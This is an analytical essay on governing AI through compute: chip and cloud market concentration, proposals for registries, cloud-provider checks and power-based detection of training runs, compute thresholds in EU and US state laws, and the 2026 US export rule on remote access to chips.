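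Nvidia helped CoreWeave enter the cloud market by giving it early access to the H100 and investing $100 million. CoreWeave then borrowed $2.3 billion against its chips. Vipra and Myers West think that Nvidia wanted more competition among clouds, partly to keep the hyperscalers from taking some of its chip design business. If they are right, CoreWeave is a real competitor, but it got into the market because a more powerful supplier wanted it there. That weakens the case that concentration among clouds is a harm and strengthens the case that concentration in chips is one. Nvidia also faces challengers, including AMD and the processors that Google designs with Broadcom. But Google's success in chips adds to the reach of a company that already has a cloud and frontier models.

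A further objection is that any given level of AI ability soon becomes cheap. OpenAI estimated that training a model to the standard of 2012 took 44 times less compute by 2020, while the usual rate of improvement in chips would have yielded only an 11-fold saving. In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest, reportedly at a fraction of the compute cost, and Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17% in a day. If many people can afford last year's frontier capabilities this year, the owners of compute have only a temporary lead.

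The AI Now Institute replies that work at the frontier still takes enormous compute, and that cheaper AI may lead people to use so much more of it that total demand rises, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. It also argues that the largest companies win either way, because they can charge more for compute if it stays scarce and run their own products at lower cost if it becomes cheap. Shares of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose on the day Nvidia's fell.

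The share prices fit this account, but it is hard to test because under it the same companies gain whatever happens. It also preserves the case against large technology companies only by weakening the claim that compute is the source of their power. If Meta and Apple would do well in a world of cheap compute, their strength comes from their customers and products.

Open-weight models raise a related difficulty. DeepSeek published its model's weights, so any cloud could host it and customers could switch between clouds. As long as such models stay close behind the frontier, no developer can charge very much for a slightly better one. Sitaraman and Narechania answer that open models still run on the same few companies' chips and clouds, that they vary in how open they are, and that dominant platforms have used open software before to entrench themselves. Their answer is convincing about chips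 and clouds, since a free model still needs rented machines and may even increase demand for them. It is less convincing about models, because open weights do make users less dependent on any one developer. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face makes commercial sense on this view, since a company that sells chips benefits from a large supply of free models to run on them.

The last objection is that large scale lowers the average cost of each unit, because fixed costs are spread over more units. Suppose a chip plant costs $20 billion and makes 10 million chips over its life. The plant has to recover $2,000 of that cost on each chip. If two such plants split the same demand, each has to recover $4,000 per chip. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one producer can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could. Training a model has a similar cost structure, because the developer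 pays for the training once and can then serve many users.

Anti-monopoly writers do not deny this. One of the two legal scholars argued in earlier work that machine learning has the characteristics of a natural monopoly. These writers conclude that governments should regulate it as they have long regulated other networks and utilities. In the example, nothing obliges a sole producer to pass on its savings. It could charge as if it had to recover $4,000 on each chip and keep the difference. Economies of scale are therefore a good argument against splitting some companies up, but they do little to justify letting those companies set their own terms.

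### Whether ownership itself has to change

The final premise is that rules which leave ownership untouched leave the main harm in place. The AI Now Institute argues that holding the industry to account requires confronting the power of the companies in it. It wants people to ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power, linked to Microsoft's monopoly, is good for society, and not just whether ChatGPT is useful. Sitaraman and Narechania add that a regulator that goes after biased applications may miss the company whose model caused the bias, and that antitrust cases take years and address one practice at a time.

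All this shows that rules about AI products are not enough, but it doesn't show that ownership has to change, and the writers' own proposals suggest that it doesn't. Vipra and Myers West would separate cloud companies from chip design and from model development, which would change who owns what and, they say, make clear which company answers for a model's safety. But they also list measures that leave ownership alone, such as a ban on bundling some hardware with software, and "common carrier" duties to serve all customers on equal terms, as a railway must. Sitaraman and Narechania recommend a similar mixture and add public provision of some resources. Balanced Economy Project's *Big Finance and Big Tech are Looting the AI Boom* goes further and calls for the break-up of concentrated AI infrastructure.

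A company under common-carrier duties would still own its data centres, but it could no longer use them to favour its own models or punish a rival. For harms to customers and competitors, then, the premise holds only in a weaker form: rules that let owners set the terms of access leave the main harm in place. The stronger form is more plausible for political harms. Even if a regulated owner had to offer its customers equal terms, it could still be rich enough to lobby, buy newspapers and matter to the stock market.

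## The case that concentrated compute makes AI governable

Sastry and colleagues give the fullest version of the safety researchers' case for using compute to oversee AI. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The most capable general-purpose models, which could also be the most dangerous, take enormous amounts of compute to build.
2. Rules on how people use finished models cannot prevent the worst harms, so governments also have to oversee how developers build them.
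3. To oversee development, a government has to keep track of something that every developer needs.
4. Compute is easier to find, withhold and measure than data, algorithms or talent, and it comes from a concentrated supply chain.
5. Governments can therefore use compute to see who is building advanced AI, influence who can build it, and enforce rules.

The second premise needs a defence, because governments usually regulate a product by restricting its sale or making its manufacturer liable for harm. Sastry and colleagues doubt that these measures would be enough for AI. A finished model runs on relatively few chips, and anyone who has the weights can copy them, so regulators could never find every copy. Criminals or hostile states could steal a model that its developer keeps private. Damage can also spread far from where the model runs, for example if someone uses it to design a new pathogen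 and shares the design.

These are good reasons to act early, but they also limit what control over compute can achieve. In 2023, researchers used one GPU and $200 to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose weights were public. A register of large data centres would not have detected this. Control over compute works best before a model's weights are released or leaked, and Sastry and colleagues accept that other policies have to deal with small-scale uses.

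### The four properties

An authority can detect large amounts of compute. In 2023 Amazon announced a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. A site like that needs building permits and a large electricity connection, and satellites can photograph it. An owner could still hide one underground or inside another industrial plant, and a photograph does not show what the chips are doing.

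Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Two users also cannot use the same computing power at the same time. Data and algorithms are much harder to withhold once they are public. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

An inspector can measure compute by counting chips and looking up their speed, memory and networking capacity. Talent is much harder to measure. Citation counts, for example, vary between fields and favour older researchers. Civil liberties also rightly limit how closely a government may monitor or direct people.

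The fourth property is supply-chain concentration, the dominance of a few companies at several stages of production. Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs to AI, and the trained model itself, on all four properties:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
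| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply-chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgments, not measurements, but the broad contrast between compute and the other inputs is hard to dispute.

Sastry and colleagues say that concentration strengthens the other three properties. It matters least for finding a large site and most for controlling or counting chips worldwide. A site with 30,000 chips would be just as easy to find if a hundred companies manufactured chips, and its owner could still disconnect any customer. But keeping that customer from getting compute anywhere requires every seller to refuse, which is much easier to arrange when there are few sellers. An inspector can count the chips in one building however concentrated the market is. A count of all the world's AI chips has to start at the factories, and it is feasible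 because TSMC makes nearly all of those chips.

Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium, which governments have tracked for decades. Compute is easier to govern in one respect, because its supply chain is more concentrated. Some steps in that chain have only one company, while the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, controls goods with both civilian and military uses that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But border guards can detect uranium by its radiation, and chips give off none. A model's weights also have no nuclear counterpart, because someone who obtains them can skip the training run, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still needs uranium.

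### A training run of 10²⁶ operations

Suppose a developer wants to carry out 10²⁶ operations on chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, about that of an H100. If the chips achieve 40% of their peak on average, each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The run then takes:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so this comes to about 2.9 million chip-days, or roughly 96 days on 30,000 chips.

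*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives a higher estimate of around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. But those inputs yield about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and about 38,000 chips would be enough for 10²⁶. Either way, the developer needs tens of thousands of chips. With 1,000, the run in the example would take about eight years, and the model would be long out of date by the end.

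The chips also need very fast connections between them. In each training step, every chip does part of the calculation, and then the chips exchange results before starting the next step. A run can involve millions of steps, so slow connections would leave expensive hardware idle. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that training large systems required chips in the same place, although better methods of splitting a run between sites would weaken that constraint.

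Thirty thousand H100 chips would draw about 38 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling, based on the server power consumption Sastry and colleagues give. The developer would use 69 million chip-hours, which would have cost nearly $390 million at the 2023 rental price of about $5.60 per chip-hour.

A cloud provider would almost certainly notice a customer reserving tens of thousands of chips with fast links between them and keeping them busy for three months. During training, the chips would exchange data in regular patterns but send little to the internet, whereas a cluster that serves users has constant outside traffic. A regulator could learn of the data center from its permits and electricity connection, and of the chips from the companies that sold them. None of this would reveal what data the developer used or what the finished model could do.

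A badly chosen reporting rule could still miss the cluster. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, required owners to report clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations a second. The 30,000 chips in the example reach only 3 × 10¹⁹, so their owner would not have had to report them, although a developer whose training run used just over 10²⁶ operations would have had to report the run.

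### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues name three things governments could use compute for. The first is visibility into who is developing and using advanced AI. Governments could require developers to report large training runs and require cloud companies to check the identity of large customers, as banks do under "know your customer" rules. They could also set up an international chip registry. Each AI chip would get an identifier that is hard to remove, and manufacturers, sellers and resellers would record every transfer in a ledger. Auditors could then look for missing chips. Regulators would also have to catch any factory that made unrecorded "ghost chips", but few factories in the world could make them.

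Better information could also calm rivalries between states. During the Cold War, exaggerated estimates of the Soviet missile force pressured the United States to build more missiles. Countries that could verify each other's use of compute might avoid a similar mistake.

Allocation means changing who gets compute, and for what. Governments already do this when they pay for university researchers' compute. Sastry and colleagues suggest more targeted help, such as subsidised compute for AI that defends against cyberattacks, so that defences are ready before the capabilities they guard against. Like anti-monopoly writers, they also want to give poorer countries and organisations outside the technology industry more access. But they concede that governments that simply buy credits from the large cloud companies may reinforce those companies' power. Their more drastic ideas include limits on chip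 production, a government reserve of compute and joint international projects.

Enforcement means preventing or punishing violations. Fines and prosecutions are still possible, but a cloud provider could also limit large amounts of compute to developers that follow the rules. A developer planning a large deployment might first have to submit audit results, and the provider could cut off its compute if it later broke the rules. Other proposals would build enforcement into the chips. Sastry and colleagues call these "highly speculative" because nobody has shown that they would work or withstand tampering. They describe another scheme, in which several parties would have to approve a risky training run before the chips would start it, as speculative too.

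The paper also calls compute governance "a double-edged sword" that governments could abuse. Even an honest regulator would hold secrets about every leading developer. Those secrets would attract spies, and staff could take them to a competitor. Sastry and colleagues therefore want to exempt consumer hardware. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. They would also review the rules every year and reserve preventive controls for harms too large to compensate afterwards. The nineteen authors disagree about which of the measures, if any, would be desirable, so their paper is a stronger argument that governments could govern compute than that they should.

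### The cloud provider as intermediary

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies do much of the day-to-day work, just as banks look for money laundering and airlines check passengers' identities. They describe four roles:

- Securer: the provider protects models and data from theft.
- Record keeper: it keeps information on who its customers are and how much compute they use.
- Verifier: it checks whether customers are doing what they have declared.
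- Enforcer: it limits or ends service to customers who break the rules.

Compute providers already collect much of the information they would need to help govern AI. They know who pays, which chips each customer rents and for how long. They usually monitor power use and traffic between machines to keep their services running. Customers can fake an identity or disguise a computing pattern, but they can hardly alter the provider's billing record of the hardware they rented. That record gives an upper limit on the size of any training run they do on that hardware, since they can't use more compute than they rented.

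Providers normally cannot see a customer's code or data, by design, so they would find it hard to check compliance with a rule against training on certain biological data, for example. Heim and colleagues oppose giving providers routine access. They hope instead for "confidential computing", in which secure hardware certifies one fact about a program without revealing the rest. When Heim and colleagues wrote, developers had not yet fully tested this for AI oversight.

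Recognising a training run from technical data is more practical, though mistakes could have serious consequences. In one experiment, a classifier identified different types of AI work with 95% accuracy. Researchers in such studies mostly ran the jobs themselves, in more uniform conditions than a commercial cloud's. Even 95% may be too low. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, 10 of which are undeclared training runs, and its classifier gets 5% of each kind wrong. It will flag nine or ten undeclared runs along with about 50 other jobs, so roughly five out of six flags will be false. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that providers ask customers to declare what they are doing and follow up doubtful cases.

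A developer could also split its training between several providers so that no single provider sees a total above the legal limit. To catch this, providers would have to keep records in a common format, and someone would have to combine them. The records would also need to include computing speed as well as total computation, because a developer that moves a partly trained model from one cloud to the next still needs a very large cluster at each one.

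The providers' own interests are a more serious problem. Sastry and colleagues warn that cloud companies have a financial reason to grant too much access, and would have government rules determine access instead. Heim and colleagues add that a company shouldn't escape oversight by running its models in its own data centres. That would close a legal loophole, but an intermediary such as a bank is useful because it keeps records separately from its customer. Google, Meta and SpaceX develop models and own large data centres, so no other company keeps records of the work they do there. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, but partly from companies that have invested in them. The proposal needs providers who are willing to report their customers, and vertical integration makes such providers scarce at the frontier.

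### Checks that do not rely on the operator's word

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, had already proposed a system meant to work even if the operator of a data centre is a hostile government. (Chinchilla is a language model.) It has three parts:

1. Firmware, the basic software built into a chip, occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights in the chip's memory.
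2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors check that repeating the training would produce the recorded weights.
3. Governments track chip sales so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

Inspectors would only need to examine a random sample of chips. Suppose a company owns a million chips and uses 30,000 of them for a forbidden run. Each chip in the sample has a 97% chance of not having been used in the run, so the chance that a sample of 100 misses the run is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. But a sample of any size would miss the run if the company had left those 30,000 chips out of its records, which is why the third part of the system is essential.

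Shavit presented the design as a set of open problems. Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and a developer could train a model on those chips undetected if the run was small enough. The system also could not stop anyone from copying a model after an illegal run.

Later work has looked for evidence outside the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 survey of such methods, concluded that power monitoring is good enough for rough detection, but that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from, for example, a climate simulation. It found no published study of how often such monitoring raises false alarms.

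Six months later, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gave error rates for detecting training that an operator has declared as inference. In ordinary large-scale training, the chips work through each step together, so the site's power use rises and falls rhythmically. The method tracks that rhythm as it drifts. On simulated data, it detected at least 96% of the misdeclared training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate, provided the meter took at least two readings a second. The result does not show whether the method could tell training from a climate simulation.

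They also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per step succeeded. In its strongest form, this method hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, it also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%. If that increase held at the frontier, which is uncertain, the 96-day run in the earlier example would take between six months and a year.

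Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a similar idea on real hardware. He recorded 23.4 hours of a GPU's electrical current with a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable, and taught a program what permitted work looked like. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches of forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. Its weak point is the reference recording of permitted work, because an operator who secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording can teach the program to accept training as normal without triggering an alarm.

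*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a data centre's connection to the outside world. An inspector would store a timestamped fingerprint of all data going in and out, and could later ask the operator to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. Like the power meters, this method works on a site the inspector already knows about and can enter. It also does not settle which kinds of work the rules should allow.

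### Few owners, or few suppliers and large sites?

Sastry and colleagues cite concentration among suppliers, cloud companies and frontier developers as evidence for their fourth property. Their measures do not require concentration in all three groups.

A chip registry depends on there being few chip manufacturers, however many companies own the chips. Power meters and network monitors depend on sites being large, and work the same way however many companies own them. Checks by cloud providers on their customers depend on a regulator being able to supervise the providers. Heim and colleagues point out that far fewer companies can host frontier AI than there are banks, and banks already carry out such checks.

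Having few compute owners matters most for withdrawing access. A developer turned away by one of five large clouds can try the other four, but the government can easily instruct all five to refuse the developer. With five hundred clouds, the government would need a shared list of banned customers and a way to catch any provider that ignored the list.

The world had roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's higher estimate. If about 530 companies had owned 30,000 each, any of them could have completed the 10²⁶ run in about 96 days. A regulator would have had far more companies to deal with, but each site would still have drawn tens of megawatts. If 16,000 companies had owned 1,000 chips each, any one of them would have needed about eight years to finish the run alone. To finish in 96 days, a developer would have had to combine the chips of about thirty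 owners, and the need for fast connections would have encouraged it to put them all in one place, where an inspector could find them.

The argument therefore requires large sites, and its global measures also require few suppliers. It doesn't require few owners, although having few makes oversight cheaper and a ban easier to enforce. Several new chip factories outside the registry would undermine the argument more than several new cloud companies would.

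## Compute thresholds and export licences in practice

Governments already regulate AI through laws on compute. A compute threshold is an amount of computing above which a duty applies, usually to report a model or assess its risks. A licensing requirement would forbid developers to train or release a model until an authority gave permission. An export licence is permission to send chips abroad or, under a recent American rule, to let certain customers use them there.

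The European Union and California have compute thresholds in force, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. No government appears to license training runs. China comes closest to licensing the release of models, because companies that offer the public generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, in practice before launch. This requirement does not depend on compute.

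### Thresholds for reporting and assessment

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The 30,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would pass that threshold in about ten days. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

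The threshold creates only a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model because of its abilities or number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold.

These duties began in August 2025 for new models, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own tests on a model and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a model off the European market. This resembles refusing a licence, except that the developer can release the model without waiting for permission and the Commission needs grounds to remove it.

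The 2023 US executive order set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, with a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers had to tell the federal government about training runs they were planning or carrying out, how they protected the weights, and how the models performed in safety tests. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, then tried to turn these requirements into a lasting regulation. BIS's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) covered both models and computing clusters. It was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

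California's law, in force since January 2026, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Developers above the threshold must publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All developers above the threshold must report critical safety incidents to that office, normally within 15 days. New York's law is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

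| Law | Line | What it reveals | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Which models pass the line; serious incidents; test results on request | European Commission, which must publish a list of the models |
| 2023 US executive order (revoked) | 10²⁶ operations, or a cluster above 10²⁰ a second | Planned and current training runs; test results; large clusters | Federal government |
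| California | 10²⁶ operations | Safety plans and model reports; incidents and internal risks | The public for plans and model reports; a state office for the rest |
| New York (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ operations | Safety plans; incidents | The public for plans; a state office for incidents |

The revoked order came closest to providing the visibility that Sastry and colleagues wanted, because it covered both training runs before they finished and the clusters that could host them. California does not require anyone to tell its officials when a run starts. The European Commission should usually be told at that point, but only by the developer.

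ITIF, an American technology-policy think tank, objected in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) that computing power is "a poor measure of AI model risk". It argued that some large models may be harmless, and that a smaller, better-performing one may be more dangerous. It wanted regulators to base thresholds on performance and update them as AI changed.

The objection is right that compute is a poor measure of risk. AlphaFold 2 used a tiny fraction of GPT-4's compute and predicted protein structures, which GPT-4 could not do. But a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it buys or rents the chips, while nobody can test a model's performance until the model exists. A compute threshold is therefore useful for deciding early whom to question, and performance tests are better for deciding what to do about the finished model.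 The EU AI Act combines the two to some extent, since the Commission can add models below the threshold and hear arguments about those above it.

These laws use compute as a measure. They rely on developers to count their own operations, and they don't require chip makers or cloud companies to check the count or deny anyone access. They would work much the same way if a hundred companies made AI chips. The American controls on chips, by contrast, depend on chokepoints in the supply chain.

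### How the remote-access rule works

Chinese companies have found it hard to buy the best AI chips, even for use outside China. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send such chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company takes delivery, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). But data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were renting computing time to Chinese customers, which is partly why those countries became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

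ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented capacity abroad made up about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026 and about a third of its compute in clusters large enough for frontier training, or the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s. ChinaTalk warns that the figures are illustrative, and in April it had estimated the overall share at more than a third.

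BIS issued its rule on remote access in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", or TPP. The companies are those with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, a list that includes China, Russia and Iran. (The rule also requires licences for most shipments to five named countries, whoever the customer is.)

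If an operator in Malaysia orders 5,000 chips, the supplier has to ask what checks the operator has made on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the operator can't or won't answer, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. The restriction also covers a customer from an unlisted country if it is training models for a Chinese company. The operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work among sites that it runs as one system, because BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers".

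The duties continue after delivery. An operator that takes on Chinese customers later must get a licence itself, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Operators that already served such customers above the limit had 90 days from 19 November to get one.

This resembles Heim and colleagues' proposal that cloud companies keep records and check their customers, but here the operator mainly has to establish the customer's nationality. It has to look into what the customer is computing mostly to see whether a Chinese company will get the resulting model, or whether an exception applies. The exception covers systems used only to rank or recommend content and products, such as a video app's feed, and the exporter has to report the arrangement.

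### Twelve million TPP in chips and years

TPP measures a chip's peak speed. The formula doubles the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can do each second, in trillions, because each step is two operations, and then multiplies by the number of bits in the numbers the chip is working on. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. The limit then comes to:

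12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

With newer hardware the number is smaller. National Law Review calculates that 223 of Nvidia's B300 chips would exceed the limit.

The limit is on speed, while the thresholds in the European and Californian laws are on total work. To compare them, divide 12 million TPP by 16 bits, which gives 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, the chips would sustain 3 × 10¹⁷. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take:

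10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 10.6 years

Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve that. Even at full 16-bit peak speed, the run would take more than four years. A run of 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold, would take nearly 13 months.

If BIS had wanted only to stop Chinese companies from completing a 10²⁶ run within a year, it could have set the limit ten times higher, at around 7,900 H100s. Its May 2025 guidance had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. 758 H100s draw about 1 megawatt, based on the server figures in the earlier example.

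A margin makes the limit harder to evade. A developer could rent slightly fewer chips than the limit from each of many unconnected data centres, but it would need about forty such contracts to assemble 30,000 chips, and the slow links between sites would make training harder. With a limit of 7,900 chips, four contracts would be enough. A margin also helps because small clusters can be dangerous without training anything, for instance if someone uses a finished model to run cyberattacks.

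Even so, the low limit suggests that BIS wants to restrict Chinese companies' overall access to advanced compute, not just their largest training runs. As ChinaTalk points out, the limit also catches large-scale inference. It applies to the combined compute of all the listed companies at a data centre, so ten Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each would exceed it, though none could train anything near the frontier.

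The exception for recommendation systems shows that BIS doesn't mean to deny Chinese companies all advanced compute, but companies could also use it to get round the rule. One company, which ChinaTalk thinks is probably TikTok's owner, provides 69% of the revenue of DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres in Malaysia's main cluster. Such a company could describe much of its computing as recommendation, and BIS would have to check whether that was true.

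### What happened to the AI Diffusion Rule

The same rule formally rescinded BIS's more ambitious *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The framework came out in the last week of the Biden administration and required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions.

Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes the rule's three tiers of countries. Eighteen allies could receive unlimited chips. Countries under an arms embargo, including China, could expect a refusal. Every other country got a default allocation of 790 million TPP, equal to about 50,000 H100s, which it could increase by making security commitments to the United States. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per customer a year, more than twice the limit in the 2026 rule, were exempt.

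The Diffusion Rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains. This licence was based on training compute, but it covered the export of a finished model, and developers did not need one to train a model.

The control on weights also gave BIS a way to restrict cloud services. Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS would presume that renting out certain computing capacity to a Chinese AI developer led to an unauthorised export of model weights, according to Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025). A cloud company therefore risked violating export law without exporting any chips.

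Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule. That week, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster attributes the decision to protests from industry and from American allies. The rule's top tier had left out friendly countries such as Israel and Iceland, as well as much of the EU. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes BIS's November 2026 statement that the rule "has never been enforced".

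Rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule reopened the gap in cloud computing. BIS filled part of it with a warning, reported in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), that helping to train models for Chinese companies might support weapons programmes or military intelligence. Companies still believed that most renting was legal. The 2026 rule restricts renting directly, based on how a data centre uses its chips, so BIS no longer needed the worldwide system or the control on model weights. The rescission also removed a federal control based on the size of a training run, and the control that replaced it is based on who the customer is.

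### Doubts about the agency's authority

BIS told companies in a 2009 advisory opinion that renting out computing was not an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation says in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that the Commerce Department had considered controls on computing services in the mid-2000s, but its legal office decided the department lacked the power.

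WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it the power to regulate remote access. BIS apparently thought it needed a new statute, and Congress has not passed the bill. A few months before the rule appeared, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie said it was "widely acknowledged" that the Commerce Department could not regulate remote access, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*.

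The doubts apply less to the rule's main requirement, a licence to ship chips when the exporter knows they are going to a particular kind of data centre. Export law has long restricted shipments because of what the buyer will do with the goods, so this requirement looks fairly secure.

BIS has weaker legal authority over chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts renting them to Chinese customers, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", even though the chips stay in the same racks and keep the same owner. WilmerHale also finds it unclear which legal prohibition the 90-day licences for existing services are supposed to lift.

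BIS now says that its 2023 controls on chips exported "for an entity" in China always covered data centres where Chinese companies used more than half of the computing, and this claim about the past is the hardest to defend. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS wants companies that read the words more narrowly to report themselves. But in October 2023 BIS wrote that it was "concerned" about Chinese use of rented computing and was still considering how to respond, which suggests that it did not think it had already banned most of it. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about earlier deployments "contestable".

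A court might not settle this soon, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from much of the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies. Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the law also let BIS act without consulting the public first.

Companies may obey in any case, because an operator that defies BIS could lose its supply of new chips. Oracle had already cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, after American officials raised concerns. The small number of suppliers strengthens BIS's position, because a foreign operator might win the argument that BIS has no authority over its services and still have nowhere else to buy comparable hardware.

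Enforcement should also be practical, if the government wants it. BIS expects only about a hundred more licence applications a year. Three data centres in Johor, in southern Malaysia, hold about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. But ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will apply the rule firmly, given Nvidia's political influence. Intermediaries have also got round earlier controls.

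### Protection from dangerous AI, or rivalry?

BIS justifies the rule with risks that safety researchers would recognise. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reports BIS's concern that advanced compute could speed up the development of weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and upset the military balance between states. The first two are dangers whoever causes them, but the third is about which country is stronger. BIS's press release (2026) describes the aim as protecting "sensitive American technology" from exploitation that threatens US national security.

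The rule's design fits rivalry with China better than it fits safety. A supplier needs a licence to give a Chinese developer access to 758 H100s in Malaysia, even if the developer has excellent safety practices, but the remote-access control wouldn't apply if a reckless American developer rented a hundred thousand there. BIS will consider applications case by case and, according to ChinaTalk, has not stated what factors it will weigh. The rule also doesn't currently cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia for a dangerous training run that the rule would restrict in Johor. That gap may only reflect the limits of export law, and ChinaTalk expects BIS to address it.

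BIS has also been willing to license direct sales of some advanced chips to China. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register set conditions for these licences. Sales of a product to China may not exceed half of its sales in the United States, manufacturers may not divert production from American customers, and buyers must screen remote users. The conditions also exclude military uses, which bears on safety, but the limits on volume and production protect American supply.

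A defender of the rule could reply that slowing a rival helps safety indirectly, because with a longer lead American developers would have time to test their models more carefully, and governments would have fewer frontier developers to watch. ChinaTalk's headline estimate is that the rule adds about six months to the United States' lead in compute. The lead in capability would grow by less, because Chinese developers can learn from American models.

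The argument is reasonable, but nothing in the rule requires developers to spend the six months that way, and they could use the time to move further ahead. The rule may also push Chinese developers towards domestic chips and stolen model weights, both of which are harder for an American agency to monitor than three large data centres in Johor. If so, the rule would temporarily reduce China's compute but also reduce the agency's visibility.

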